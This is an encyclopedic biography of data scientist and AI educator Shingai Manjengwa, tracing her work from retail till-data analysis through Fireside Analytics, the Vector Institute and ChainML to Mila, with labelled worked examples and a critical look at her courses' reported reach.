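# Shingai Manjengwa: data scientist, AI educator and founder of Fireside Analytics

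## Education and early work in retail data, to 2014

Shingai Manjengwa is a Zimbabwean-born data scientist who leads education programmes at Mila, an artificial intelligence (AI) research institute in Quebec, Canada. The World Innovation Summit for Education (WISE) lists her title at Mila as Senior Director, Education and Development in its speaker biography, *Shingai Manjengwa*. In 2015, she founded Fireside Analytics, a company that teaches data science.

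Data science combines statistics, programming and knowledge of a field to draw useful conclusions from that field's data. A data scientist working for a supermarket needs enough statistics to tell a real change in sales from normal variation, enough programming to handle millions of records, and enough knowledge of shops to expect higher sales on payday.

Machine learning is a way of building software that finds patterns in example data instead of following rules written by hand. If the supermarket wanted to reorder milk automatically, a programmer could write a rule to order 100 bottles when stock falls below 50. With machine learning, the programmer instead feeds in several years of sales records, and the software adjusts its internal numbers until its forecasts fit them. AI is a broader and vaguer term for software that does things people usually call intelligent, such as recognising a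 face or translating a sentence. Most of what is called AI today is machine learning, including language models, the text-producing systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. People in the field use all these terms loosely, and the distinctions matter less than their shared dependence on data.

### Harare, Cape Town and Synovate Aztec

Manjengwa grew up in Harare, the capital of Zimbabwe. Her mother tongue is Shona, according to allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026), an interview by Radio France Internationale. She took a Bachelor of Commerce at the University of Cape Town in South Africa, majoring in politics, philosophy and economics. Public Policy Forum's *Shingai Manjengwa*, a biography from a Canadian policy organisation, also lists a certificate in project management from the same university. None of this was training in computing, though an economics major usually involves some statistics.

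Manjengwa's first job after university was analysing point-of-sale data, the records a shop's till makes of each item sold, with its price, time and place. She did this for retailers and for manufacturers, including Johnson & Johnson and Colgate. She described the job to the publisher Elvis Boniface at the education summit WISE 11, and he reported it in *Pockets of excellence of people are breaking barriers at the frontier*.

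She did not name the employer in that interview, but the description fits Synovate Aztec, where she worked for five years in Johannesburg and Cape Town. Aztec began in Sydney in 1995 and sold market research drawn from the till records of grocery, liquor and pharmacy chains. The research group Synovate bought it in March 2005, according to Daily Research News Online's *Synovate Buys in Sydney* (2005). Synovate's chief executive, Adrian Chedore, called Aztec's information "trade currency" in the grocery business. The phrase makes sense because a manufacturer and a supermarket negotiating over shelf space both need sales figures that the other side will accept, and a third party that collects figures from many shops can supply them.

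The report of the 2005 sale mentions Aztec's business in Australia, New Zealand, other parts of Asia Pacific and the UK, but none in Africa. So the South African operation was probably only a few years old when Manjengwa joined. If she spent five years there before leaving for Canada in 2013, she joined around 2008.

By the end of her time at Aztec, Manjengwa was an account director. The most detailed source on the job is *Shingai Manjengwa, MSBA '14*, a student profile from NYU Stern, the New York business school where she studied next. She managed a team of 11 business analysts, account executives and managers. Her clients were large multinational and domestic consumer goods companies that together accounted for 22 percent of Aztec's client service revenue nationally. She negotiated their contracts and had overall responsibility for the analysis they received.

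The business school published these figures to promote a student, and they probably came from Manjengwa herself. The 22 percent is a share of an unknown total, so it doesn't show how much money was involved. It also measures Aztec's revenue from the clients in her portfolio, not how much business she brought in. Still, Aztec must have thought well of her to give one account director responsibility for more than a fifth of its national service revenue.

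### What an analyst does with till records

An example with invented numbers shows what the work involves. A South African supermarket sells two brands of tea. In week 2 it cuts the price of Brand A from 30 rand (R30) to R24, then puts it back up. Brand B costs R28 throughout.

| Week | Brand A price | Brand A boxes sold | Brand A revenue | Brand B boxes sold | Brand B revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
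| 1 | R30 | 1,000 | R30,000 | 800 | R22,400 |
| 2 (price cut) | R24 | 1,200 | R28,800 | 650 | R18,200 |
| 3 | R30 | 900 | R27,000 | 800 | R22,400 |

*Illustration with invented figures.*

After a 20 percent price cut, Brand A sold 20 percent more boxes in week 2, but revenue fell by 4 percent, from R30,000 to R28,800. To take in the same money at the lower price, the shop had to sell 25 percent more boxes (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25), or 1,250. If each box costs the shop R20, its margin on Brand A fell by more than half, from R10,000 to R4,800.

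Sales of Brand A dipped to 900 boxes in week 3, once the old price returned, most likely because some shoppers had stocked up. Over the two weeks together, the brand sold 2,100 boxes, compared with 2,000 in two normal weeks. Half of the apparent gain was tea that people would have bought a week later anyway.

The answer also depends on whether the client is a supermarket or a manufacturer, and Aztec worked for both. Brand B lost 150 boxes in the week of the cut, so most of Brand A's extra sales seem to have come from Brand B. The supermarket's total tea revenue fell from R52,400 to R47,000, which gives its manager good reason to be unhappy. The maker of Brand A might be pleased, since its share of all boxes sold rose from 56 to 65 percent.

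A careful analyst would not trust even this much yet, because Week 2 might have included a payday or a cold snap, or Brand B might have run out of stock. Analysts usually compare the results with those of similar shops that kept the old price that week, and attribute only the difference to the price cut.

### SQL and the "translator"

Nobody receives a table like the one above ready-made. The tills produce one line for each item in each sale, and a large chain produces millions of lines, which sit in a database. To get anything out, an analyst writes a query in SQL, the standard language for asking questions of a database. The query for the Brand A columns could look like this:

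```
SELECT week, price, SUM(units), SUM(units * price)
FROM sales
WHERE product = 'Brand A tea'
GROUP BY week, price;
```

The query selects the lines for Brand A tea from the sales table, groups them by week and price, and adds up the boxes and the money for each group. The language is fairly easy to start on, but learning what the database holds takes longer. For example, "price" could mean the price on the shelf or what the customer paid after a discount at the till. If an analyst guesses wrong, the query still runs, but the revenue column is wrong.

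Manjengwa learned SQL on the job. She told Boniface that she picked it up from colleagues, from the manual and by testing things, and that nobody laid it out for her as "module one or module two". Gormely (2022) writes in *Vector's Shingai Manjengwa named one of Ryerson DMZ's Women of the Year* that after her degree she was working in a field she had not studied, so she questioned the developers who worked with the hardware, software and algorithms. She then connected their answers to what the business side needed to know. "Once I started asking questions, people were forthcoming," she recalled, adding that she had to go to them.

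When Manjengwa calls herself a translator, she means between technical and business staff. In the tea example, the developer knows how the system stores a discount, and the brand manager wants to know whether to repeat the promotion. Someone has to turn the manager's question into a query and the result into advice. Manjengwa told Gormely that she learned out of necessity to break complex subjects down into ideas that different people can follow. "After all these years I'm still a translator," she said of her work at the research institute where she was by then a director.

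Both accounts are her own, given years later, and she may have tidied them in hindsight. But the two interviews agree, and anyone in her job at Aztec would have needed this skill, because an account director answers to clients who want a recommendation and depends on analysts who work with tables.

### Toronto and NYU Stern

Manjengwa moved to Canada in 2013 and settled in Toronto. She looked at several graduate programmes in analytics, including MBAs with an analytics focus, before she found a new master's degree at New York University's Stern School of Business. All her experience was in retail, and she told the school she wanted to see how other industries used data and to learn the newer methods in theory and in practice.

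The degree was the Master of Science in Business Analytics, which is roughly data science applied to company decisions. Stern announced it on 23 April 2012, according to KDnuggets' *NYU Stern Announces New Masters in Business Analytics* (2012), with teaching to begin in May 2013. If the first class started on schedule and Manjengwa found the programme only after moving to Canada, as described in the Stern profile, she applied and enrolled within a few months of arriving.

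She was in the first class, the class of 2014. That year, NYU Stern taught the degree in five modules over twelve months, rotating between its Greenwich Village campus in New York and the university's campus in Shanghai. The schedule suited people with jobs and let a student live in Toronto. For a cohort a few years later, NYU Stern put the group projects and individual work at 20 to 25 hours a week on top of the modules, and the first class's workload was probably not much lighter. The format has changed several times since 2014, and later descriptions mention London, Abu Dhabi and Singapore.

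Sixty students enrolled from 19 countries, "from Argentina to Zimbabwe", according to the school's welcome announcement. Manjengwa may well have been the Zimbabwean. A quarter of the class, or about 15 people, were women, according to Poets&Quants' *A Unique, First-Mover MSBA Program Celebrates 10 Years*. NYU Stern had designed the course for executives with at least ten years of work experience, and the first class averaged eleven. Manjengwa had about five at Aztec, so she was probably one of the more junior students.

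At the programme's launch, Eitan Zemel, then a vice dean at Stern, named five skills it would teach: acquiring and managing data, working with models and algorithms, understanding business systems, sensitivity to society and privacy, and a bent for innovation. While she was a student, Manjengwa gave a more concrete list of probabilistic models for finance (which estimate how likely each possible outcome is), prediction, data visualisation and coding.

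The programme's academic director, Anindya Ghose, told Poets&Quants that the early curriculum put the most emphasis on prediction. The tea table records what shoppers did. A predictive model uses the same records to estimate what they will do next, for instance at a price the shop has never tried. A straight line through the table's two prices gives about 1,130 boxes at R26, but two prices are far too few to rely on, and a real model would use data from hundreds of weeks and shops. Ghose said the course later shifted towards causal inference, the study of why something happened. For the tea, this means asking whether the price cut itself caused the extra sales, which is a harder question. Manjengwa's class took place before this shift.

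She found much of the material new but the software intuitive and the general approach familiar. She most valued learning judgement, both in choosing tools ("the real education has been when to use what particular application") and in drawing out the findings that matter to a business. She was particularly looking forward to the Shanghai module because she saw China as Africa's biggest investor, and she planned to use what she learned to serve African as well as international markets. She still seems to have had a career in commercial analytics in mind, and nothing in the Stern profile suggests that she meant to become a teacher.

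Alongside the degree she volunteered for World Literacy Canada, a charity, where she developed the digital media strategy. She first set up Google Analytics, a free tool that records how many people visit a website, how they got there and which pages they look at, and began tracking and analysing the main figures. She then used the results to oversee the building of a new website, and put in place plans for social media and for AdWords, Google's system for selling advertisements next to search results. The Stern profile gives no figures for traffic or donations before and after, so the effect of her work on the charity is unknown.

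Manjengwa graduated in 2014 and, according to IBM Skills Network's *Shingai Manjengwa*, founded Fireside Analytics the following year.

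## Fireside Analytics: online courses, a high school and a children's book, from 2015

Manjengwa started Fireside Analytics in Toronto as a consulting firm. A client would give her a dataset, and she would study it and write a report. "The company was supposed to be just consulting," she told Gormely, but she quickly found that clients wanted to learn how she reached her conclusions as much as they wanted the conclusions themselves.

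She described the same discovery to Boniface. Many people she met in Canada knew about data science but had never met a data scientist, and when she told them which media were performing best, they asked, "how did you know that?" She decided that people had to learn about data before they could use it. This belief helps her sell courses, but it is also reasonable, because a brand manager who has never considered that shoppers stock up during a price cut can misread a correct sales report.

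The company's name comes from the same wish to explain. In a 2026 Radio France Internationale interview carried by allAfrica, Manjengwa said (in French) that she wanted people to understand AI as if they were sitting around a fire, and that she had no interest in dazzling them with "mathematical acrobatics". In 2015 she would have been explaining data analysis more than AI.

A chance meeting with people from IBM led Manjengwa to start teaching on a large scale. She wrote material for Cognitive Class, IBM's free online learning site, which began as Big Data University.

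### The courses and the case-study method

IBM lists Manjengwa or her company as staff on at least three Cognitive Class courses. The largest is Big Data University's *Data Science 101*, an 11-hour introduction with no prerequisites. Working data scientists talk about their jobs, and the modules cover their daily work, the tools they use, how a company should recruit them and how to structure a final report. Big Data University offers the course and credits Fireside Analytics as staff, so it's unclear how much of it Manjengwa wrote.

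Fireside Analytics' *Data Privacy Fundamentals* is shorter, at three hours, and uses five data breaches from 2012 to 2015. Most modules pair a law or a set of principles with a breach. One, for instance, pairs Canada's private-sector privacy law with the theft of data on 40 million payment cards and 70 million customers from the American retailer Target. In a much smaller breach, the American company Doritex exposed the social security numbers of just over 500 job applicants. The exam also asks learners to justify what they would do if they knew how to hack a colleague's password.

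Fireside Analytics' *Digital Analytics & Regression*, a six-hour course for beginners, is the course that best shows her method. It follows one case about search engines from start to finish. Learners define a business problem, work out what data they need, write scripts in R (a programming language for statistics) to build a model, and present the findings to a business audience. They could do all of this in a web browser through IBM's Data Scientist Workbench, without installing anything.

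Regression fits a line or curve to data to estimate how one quantity changes with another. For example, an online shop might buy advertisements next to search results. Its business problem is whether to buy more, and the data it needs are weekly advertising spend and weekly orders.

| Week | Advertising spend | Orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 30 |
| 2 | $200 | 38 |
| 3 | $300 | 52 |
| 4 | $400 | 60 |

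*Illustration with invented figures.*

In R, the model takes one line:

```
model <- lm(orders ~ ad_spend, data = weeks)
```

The command finds the straight line that makes the squared gaps between the line and the actual orders add up to as little as possible. Here the line is:

orders = 19 + 0.104 × advertising spend

So the shop would expect about 19 orders a week with no advertising, and about 10 more for each extra $100 it spends. If it makes $8 on each order before advertising costs, the extra $100 brings in only about $83, so more advertising would lose money. A beginner who looked only at the model might miss this and report that advertising works, because the model doesn't include the profit per order. The shop may also have advertised more in weeks that were going to be busy anyway.

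The course description compares data science to a triathlon. Programming is the cycling, because it needs the most investment in equipment. Mathematics, statistics and modelling are the swimming, and communication and knowledge of the field are the running. Someone brilliant at one can learn the other two. Manjengwa, a commerce graduate, started with communication and knowledge of the field, and learned the technical side at work.

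She says she teaches through cases partly because she learned that way. She told Gormely that her approach "really reflected my own journey learning the industry", which meant breaking everything down to basic concepts, asking many questions and assuming nothing. She also sympathizes with her students. She told Boniface that many are working people under pressure with little time for theory, so she explains topics with cases relevant to their jobs.

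With this method, a learner who has followed one case about search engines may not recognise the same problem in a hospital. Statistics would help, but the six-hour course has little room to teach it and requires a basic understanding beforehand.

### Half a million registrations

Most biographies of Manjengwa include a count of learners. In May 2019, the technology publisher O'Reilly (2019) reported over 300,000 registered learners on platforms such as Cognitive Class and Coursera, a commercial course site. That October, the parenting blogger Dawn (2019) gave the figure as 350,000 in *Introduce Kids to Data Science*. Fireside Analytics later claimed 420,000 on its own site. Startupfest, a Canadian festival for start-ups, reported over 450,000 in 2020, and ARMA Canada, a records managers' association, reported over 500,000 in 2021. Gormely reported more than half a million in March 2022.

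All these figures probably come from Manjengwa or her company. They count registrations, so they include anyone who signed up, watched one video and never came back. If the company added up each course's enrolments, a person who took three courses counts three times. The wording has also become looser over the years. WISE now describes programmes that "have reached over 500,000 learners", which sounds like more than signing up.

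The public enrolment figures for individual courses add up to well below the 300,000 claimed in 2019. In September 2026 Cognitive Class showed about 181,000 enrolments for *Data Science 101*, 18,400 for *Data Privacy Fundamentals* and 5,160 for the regression course. IBM's separate Skills Network catalogue listed 6,220 for Fireside Analytics' *Digital Analytics & Regression*. Even with the higher regression figure, the three courses total about 206,000.

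The rest could come from Coursera or from courses that IBM has since withdrawn. IBM's *What is Data Science?* covers much of the same material as *Data Science 101* and has about 1.32 million enrolments on Coursera, but IBM credits its own instructors, Rav Ahuja and Alex Aklson, and does not name Fireside Analytics. If Manjengwa's total included everyone enrolled in that course, it should by now be far above 500,000. The total is plausible, but the course listings don't confirm it.

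Neither IBM nor Fireside Analytics has published a completion rate for these courses or any test of what people learned. Usually, most people who sign up for a free online course don't finish it. If one in ten finished these, that would be 50,000 completions, still a large number for a small company, but the real share could be much higher or lower.

*Data Science 101* has a good rating, 4.6 out of 5 from about 17,700 reviews. There is roughly one review for every ten enrolments, though, and people who gave up in the first hour are probably under-represented. Passing would not prove much either, since the privacy course has a pass mark of 60 percent. Review questions count for 40 percent of the marks and the exam for 60 percent, so a learner with full marks on the review questions needs only a third of the exam marks to pass.

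The remaining evidence is anecdotal. Manjengwa told Boniface that people from all over the world say her courses helped them change careers, and that a woman from Jordan had just sought her out at the summit. There is no reason to doubt this, but these accounts don't show how the courses affected the typical learner.

### A high school course for credit

Manjengwa also founded Fireside Analytics Academy, a registered private high school in Ontario that taught data science online. Its course was listed as IDC4U, Ontario's code for Grade 12 interdisciplinary studies. Fireside Analytics' *High School Data Science* (2018) describes a course that combined business studies, computer programming and statistics and taught them through real-life cases, with live tutors for technical questions and free extra material on Cognitive Class. "Don't just memorize lines of code, understand them," the company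 told prospective students. It promoted the subject mostly on job prospects, saying that demand for data skills exceeded supply and that experienced data scientists earned roughly US$70,000 to US$150,000 a year.

Fireside Analytics Academy's *Terms and Conditions* set the usual age at 14 to 18 and required a parent's permission for anyone under 18. Adults could enrol, but only to learn the skills.

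Unlike members of a coding club, students who completed the course earned a credit towards the Ontario high school diploma. Schools use its course code, IDC4U, for many subjects, but a student can count the code only once. Blyth Academy Online's *IDC4U*, a rival private school's course in AI, gives the example of a student who takes both that course and one called The Elite Athlete but earns a single credit.

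Manjengwa's biographies often describe the course as ministry-inspected. O'Reilly's version refers to the "Ministry of Education in Canada", but Canada has no national education ministry, and the inspector was Ontario's. Private schools in the province run independently and get no government funding, according to the *Ontario 2023 Student Transfer Guide* (2023) from CMEC, Canada's council of education ministers. The ministry may inspect them, and they must accept inspection if they want to grant diploma credits.

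The Ontario Ministry of Education bases its inspection reports on classroom visits, talks with the principal and staff, samples of students' work, the school's policies and records, and documents the school sends in advance. The inspectors are ministry staff who belong to the province's professional body for teachers and hold a supervisory qualification. They don't need to know data science. So inspection is decent evidence that a school teaches, marks and keeps records by the province's rules, but not that its course is better than others or that its graduates can analyse data. The Government of Ontario warns parents not to read its lists of private schools as endorsements.

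Fireside Analytics called the course Canada's first data science curriculum to issue an Ontario high school credit, and WISE calls it Canada's first ministry-inspected high school data science course. The Academy's terms make a broader claim, "the first curriculum in Data Science for High School participants", without limiting it to Canada. A claim limited to Canada is believable for 2018, when few schools taught the subject. But all of these claims seem to originate with Manjengwa or her company, and online private schools often advertise courses as "first in Canada", as Blyth Academy Online does with its AI course.

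O'Reilly reported in May 2019 that three private high schools in Ontario also offered the curriculum, and Dawn gave the same number that October. Neither named the schools. The Academy had to report its enrolment to the ministry, but it has not published how many students took the course or earned the credit.

### A keynote and a picture of data science for children, 2019

On 2 May 2019 Manjengwa gave a 15-minute keynote in London at the Strata Data Conference, an industry event that O'Reilly ran with the software company Cloudera. O'Reilly's *Highlights from the Strata Data Conference in London 2019* (2019) gives the title as "Building data science capacity in your organization". She argued that a company can only use data to raise profits or cut costs if its teams have the skills to spot opportunities and take part in data projects. She drew on her online learners, on high school students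 and on college graduates starting second careers, and told business leaders how to build those skills across levels and departments.

This applies the lesson from her first consulting clients to a whole company. It was also well received, with an average rating of 4.65, though from only 20 ratings on O'Reilly.

That September, the Ontario television station CHCH featured her new children's book, *The Computer and the Cancelled Music Lessons*, illustrated by Marilyne Cormier (Brody, 2019, *Start learning today*). In the story, written for children aged 5 to 12, a student uses data to solve a problem at school, so readers see data science applied to something that matters to them before they meet any code or formulas. Dawn, who home-schools her four children, recommended that parents read the book with their children and discuss it, and valued it as much for problem solving as for data.

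The book defines data science as "the process of ethically acquiring, engineering, analyzing, visualizing and monetizing data", where "engineering" means getting raw data into a usable form. *Data Science 101* uses nearly the same definition for adults. Putting ethics first is sensible in a book for children, who will hand over plenty of their own data. "Monetizing" fits a career spent with retailers and consumer brands, but it is an odder choice, because a student with a problem at school isn't trying to make money, and much useful data science in health or government isn't done for money either.

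### The company today

Manjengwa told Boniface that she could find experts to help develop courses, but Fireside Analytics could only grow as fast as she produced material. This was part of the appeal of the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto where she took a job. She kept the company while she worked there, and in about 2020 it listed her as chief executive alongside her new post.

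Her biographies differ on whether she is still Fireside's CEO. The Public Policy Forum calls her the "founder and past CEO" in a text from her time at a later employer, ChainML. Startupfest's more recent biography, which mentions her post at Mila, calls her founder and CEO and describes the company as an AI education and consulting firm. She most likely stepped back for a while and then returned, although the Forum may have made a mistake.

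Fireside Analytics is active, and Manjengwa runs it. In October 2026 Our Kids, a Canadian directory of schools and camps, published a message from her as founder and CEO and advertised live online AI workshops for families with children aged 10 and up. A one-hour session costs $40 per household. Fireside Analytics' *Intro to AI Fundamentals* describes a typical class as a short demonstration, a creative activity with tools such as chatbots and image generators, a discussion, and something to take away. The autumn sessions ran until late November, and the company offers group workshops, starting at $950, until the end of 2027.

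The Our Kids listing does not include the high school course, and neither WISE nor Startupfest mentions the Academy in its recent biography of Manjengwa. The workshops require no coding and carry no credit.

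## The Vector Institute, ChainML and public recognition, 2020 to 2024

By October 2020 Manjengwa was working at the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto. The governments of Canada and Ontario fund it, according to its *Who we work with*. A national AI strategy links it with the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute and with Mila, where Manjengwa works now. Vector's purpose is partly economic. Its *New program aims to accelerate AI-fueled growth for small-and-medium-sized businesses* (2021) describes that purpose as Canadian leadership in the "knowledge, creation, and use of AI" to foster growth. The use of AI depends on people in companies and hospitals, and Manjengwa's job was to help train them.

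Her earliest known title at Vector was technical education specialist, according to Public Policy Forum (2020). By February 2021 she was director of professional development, and she still held that title in April 2022. Later biographies call her Vector's former director of technical education. Both titles may refer to the same job, because a biography on ARMA Canada's site from her time at Vector gives her title as "Director of Professional Development/ Technical Education".

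Her biographies don't give the dates she joined or left the Vector Institute. She must have left between late April 2022 and 18 October 2023, when she gave a keynote at the Big Data Toronto conference as head of AI education at ChainML, a start-up. Speaker pages don't narrow this down much, because organisers update only some parts of them. For example, a page from FWD50, a Canadian conference on digital government, lists her 2020 title at Vector above a biography that describes her job at Mila.

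### Turning research into courses

Gormely describes her work at Vector as turning AI research into forms industry could use, such as talks, blog posts, workshops and courses. Researchers mostly write papers for other researchers. A paper on bias in face recognition might mostly show that a new method beats older ones on a standard test, but a company wants to know whether its own product is biased, how to check, and what a fix would cost.

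Manjengwa told Boniface that she had been the bottleneck at Fireside Analytics. At Vector, she said, she had access to more than 600 researchers working on "topics that no one person was an expert on", which made her material more varied and sophisticated.

The course "Bias in AI" began on 1 February 2021, ran online for five weeks and was full before it opened, according to the Vector Institute (2021). A federal programme that supports research in smaller companies helped pay for it. Sayyed Nezhadi, a Vector researcher and doctoral candidate, taught the course, with guest speakers from industry. Manjengwa spoke for the course as director, but how much of it she designed is unknown.

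Bias here means that a system treats some groups of people worse than others without good reason, often because of the data it learned from. Vector Institute's *Annual Report 2020–21* (2021) acknowledged that the technology the institute develops can "perpetuate and exacerbate biases". Participants worked on software for text and software for images. In the 2022 course, they trained a model of each kind, looked for bias in it and tried to reduce it, according to Woods (2022) in *Bias in AI Program*. Each company finished with a project on its own business.

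Armilla, a company that checks the quality of other firms' machine-learning models, used personnel data to examine whether men and women were promoted fairly. An example with invented numbers shows why this is difficult to judge.

| Department | Men promoted | Women promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 20 of 80 (25%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Customer support | 1 of 20 (5%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Whole company | 21 of 100 (21%) | 9 of 100 (9%) |

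*Illustration with invented figures.*

Each department promotes men and women at the same rate, yet across the company a man is more than twice as likely to be promoted. If the company trained a model on these records to suggest promotions, without including the department, the model would tend to favour men. Deleting the column for sex might not help, since a first name or a gap for parental leave can reveal it. Including the department removes the gap in the table, but doesn't show whether the company steers women into customer support. Armilla's chief executive, Dan Adamson, told Woods that the team's results raised "both ethical and technical issues", and that his staff experimented with corrections, including retraining the model.

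EthicalAI, a consulting firm, worked with photographs of faces. Software trained on a dataset with few older faces, for instance, will probably make more mistakes with older people. The firm used a second model to generate variations of the existing faces, so it could add more of the rare kinds before training. This avoids collecting and labelling thousands of new photographs, although a generator trained on few older faces may produce poor images of them.

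Only 18 people from six companies took the 2022 course. Woods interviewed two satisfied companies for Vector's own website and reported no test of whether participants' products became less biased. EthicalAI did continue its project afterwards and extended it to three-dimensional images.

In February 2022, 104 students applied for the first run of Vector's free six-week online introduction to machine learning for Black and Indigenous students. Vector accepted 50, from 18 universities and colleges, and 29 completed the course, including a final paper and presentation, according to Gormely (2022), in *Students win award at inaugural Introduction to Machine Learning course*. Manjengwa said the goal was to develop "the pipeline of ML and AI talent" among these groups. Three of the students were due to start internships at Vector that May.

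A completion rate of 58 percent is high for a free online course, but Vector picked the students and gave them live teaching. The four winners of the best final project prize were a master's student, two doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher, so some of the beginners were already well trained in related fields. Vector later lengthened the course to nine weeks and paid $500 to each student who completed it. Vector Institute's *Empowering Black & Indigenous Students in Machine Learning* calls for some programming and university-level mathematics or statistics, and directs applicants who can't program to a three-day course that starts from Excel.

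### AI training for healthcare workers

From 2020 to 2023, Manjengwa also sat on the advisory council of Accelerating AI in Healthcare, according to the Public Policy Forum. Vector ran the programme with the Michener Institute, the teaching arm of a large Toronto hospital network, to prepare clinicians and managers to use AI. The institute's *Accelerating the adoption of AI in health care* lists questions they should be able to answer, such as "How do I recognize when AI fails?"

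The federally funded Future Skills Centre contributed about $1.59 million over three years. Future Skills Centre's *Accelerating the Appropriate Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2023), the project team's final evaluation, counts roughly 900 participants. More than half of them attended one of two symposia, the first of which lasted three hours. The certificate course for clinicians enrolled 157 people, the one for healthcare leaders 103, the one in medical imaging and radiation 100, and the one in mental health 36. Another 12 people joined a mentoring programme.

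The leaders' course changed the most. It first ran over three Saturdays, and 13 of 18 registered leaders completed it. The team extended it to four Saturdays, and 12 of 17 completed it. The team then cut it to half a day, and 55 of 67 completed it. The evaluation calls the half-day format the most successful, which is true of attendance, but nobody can learn as much in four hours as in four Saturdays. The team may still have been right to choose it if most executives would otherwise have learned nothing.

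Participants rated their own knowledge, confidence and skill higher after the courses, mostly in questionnaires and interviews around the time of the course. People who give up their evenings for a course may be inclined to feel that they learned from it. According to the evaluation, lasting change in institutions would need more time and continued effort. In its 2024 summary of the project, the Future Skills Centre credits it with "improved patient care and outcomes" and more accurate diagnoses. None of the effectiveness measures in the evaluation concerns diagnoses or patients' health, so there is little evidence for these larger claims.

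Manjengwa's role was advisory, and she probably represented Vector on the council. The people who designed and taught the courses were mostly responsible for their successes and failures.

She also served on the board of the Institute on Governance during her Vector years, though her biographies give no dates. The institute is an independent charity, founded in 1990, that helps governments and other public bodies decide who has authority, how they make decisions and how they answer for them. Volunteer board members oversee the organisation, according to the institute's *About Us* page.

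### ChainML and conversational analytics

Manjengwa led AI education and solutions engineering at ChainML, which had offices in Toronto and San Francisco. Solutions engineering means fitting a company's product to each customer's needs. According to FWD50, she worked with clients from the first idea for an AI product to a version they could afford to run.

The company specialised in conversational analytics, software that lets people question a database in ordinary language. A language model writes the SQL, which brand managers at Synovate Aztec had needed an analyst to do when they had a question about sales.

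Suppose the manager of Brand A tea, from the earlier example, types: "Did we bring in more money during the price cut than the week before?" The software passes the question to a language model, along with a description of the tables and columns in the database. The model writes a query:

```
SELECT week, SUM(units * price_paid)
FROM sales
WHERE product = 'Brand A tea' AND week IN (1, 2)
GROUP BY week;
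```

The database runs the query and returns R30,000 for week 1 and R28,800 for week 2. The model then puts the result into words: "No. Revenue fell by 4 percent, from R30,000 to R28,800." This takes a few seconds, and the manager does not have to see any SQL.

But the database may also have a `shelf_price` column, which leaves out the discount. If the model uses that column, it calculates week 2 revenue as 1,200 boxes at R30, or R36,000. The manager then reads, "Yes. Revenue rose by 20 percent, from R30,000 to R36,000." This answer is as fluent and precise as the correct one, and the manager may repeat a promotion that lost money.

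The database did the sum correctly but with the wrong price, so this error differs from a typical hallucination, in which a language model makes up a fact. A human analyst can make the same mistake, but an experienced one knows to watch for it, and a careful one asks which price the manager means.

Companies can reduce the risk by showing users the query, defining "revenue" in advance, and testing the software on questions an analyst has already answered. Each of these steps requires someone who knows the data, so the software replaces some of the translator's work but not the hardest part. ChainML's clients therefore needed education. FWD50 promises "accurate, insightful responses" in its description but gives no error rate.

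### Theoriq

ChainML then moved on to a more ambitious product, Theoriq, which was designed to let AI agents from different developers work together. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as finding data, analysing it and writing a report. Startupfest describes Theoriq as a "base layer" on which independent developers, researchers and smaller companies can build and share agents. Manjengwa's job included bringing in partners.

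A supermarket might use one developer's agent to collect sales figures, another's to forecast demand and a third's to draft the order. The supermarket and the developers may not know or trust each other, so they need agreed rules on who does what and who gets paid. Theoriq used smart contracts for this. A smart contract is a small program on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly so no single owner can secretly change it. The contract could hold the supermarket's money and release it when the forecast arrives.

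This makes payments and records easier to check, but it doesn't improve the forecast. A contract can easily confirm that a file has arrived, but judging its contents requires another agent, a person, or waiting to see how much tea sells. Many customers would also be content with an ordinary company that runs the agents and sends a bill. The blurb for Manjengwa's Startupfest talk described her as "not trying to sell you on Blockchain".

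Elevate, a Canadian technology festival, later listed her with the same two responsibilities at "Theoriq (ChainML Labs)". The Org, a directory of companies and their staff, lists her as a founding board member of Theoriq alongside her current work at Mila. The directory gives no dates for the board seat, and her other biographies don't mention it.

### Awards and a fellowship

The Public Policy Forum gave Manjengwa its Emerging Leader award in 2020. The award dates from 2005 and goes to young Canadians who show leadership in public policy and civic discourse, according to the Forum's *Emerging Leader Award*. Winners are supposed to be early in their careers. Manjengwa had worked for about twelve years by then, but only five of them in education. The Forum does not explain how it chooses the winner.

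The pandemic had ruled out the usual dinner, so the Forum honoured her online on 15 October 2020. At the same session, it honoured Murray Sinclair, the senator who had led Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, and Elyse Allan, a former chief executive of GE Canada. By the time Manjengwa was at ChainML, the Forum listed her as a fellow. Her profile there doesn't include a start date or a description of the fellowship.

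In March 2022 she was one of 46 winners of the first Women of the Year awards from the DMZ, a start-up incubator at what is now Toronto Metropolitan University. Gormely reported more than 600 nominees, but DMZ (2022) reported "nearly 600 nominations". There may have been well under 600 candidates, because one person can receive several nominations. The winners ranged from the head of Google Canada to founders of young companies, and included Janet Bannister, a member of Vector's board. The DMZ said the tech and business community had "curated" the award. It didn't name any judges, and the only criteria it gave were outstanding accomplishments and impact.

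## Mila and her public positions on AI in education, 2025 and 2026

Mila is a non-profit research institute in Montreal with a community of more than 1,500 people. It specialises in deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's language models, which passes data through many layers of simple calculations. Yoshua Bengio, who won computing's best-known prize, the Turing Award, founded Mila, and the Université de Montréal and McGill University are its partners, according to TechIntelPro's *Udemy & Mila Partner for Global Responsible AI Skills Training* (2025). The governments of Canada and Quebec support it. Bengio is now an adviser, and the new scientific director is Hugo Larochelle, a former head of Google Brain's Montreal lab, whose appointment BetaKit covered in *New era at Mila as Hugo Larochelle named scientific director*.

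Manjengwa probably joined Mila in 2024 or 2025, though none of her biographies gives the date. She was still at ChainML when Boniface interviewed her at the WISE 11 summit in late 2023, and she stayed there long enough to work on Theoriq. By January 2026 she was Mila's senior director of education and development. WISE credits her with designing and delivering Mila's education programmes, but at least one of the main programmes began before she joined.

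### Courses for researchers, officials and office workers

TRAIL, short for Trustworthy and Responsible AI Learning, is a 12-hour live course for machine-learning researchers. Mila has awarded a certificate for the course since 2023, so Manjengwa inherited it. Only students and researchers affiliated with Mila can take it. The first of its three modules introduces AI ethics, the second covers tools for finding and reducing risks during a project, and the third has researchers practise assessing the impact of their own work.

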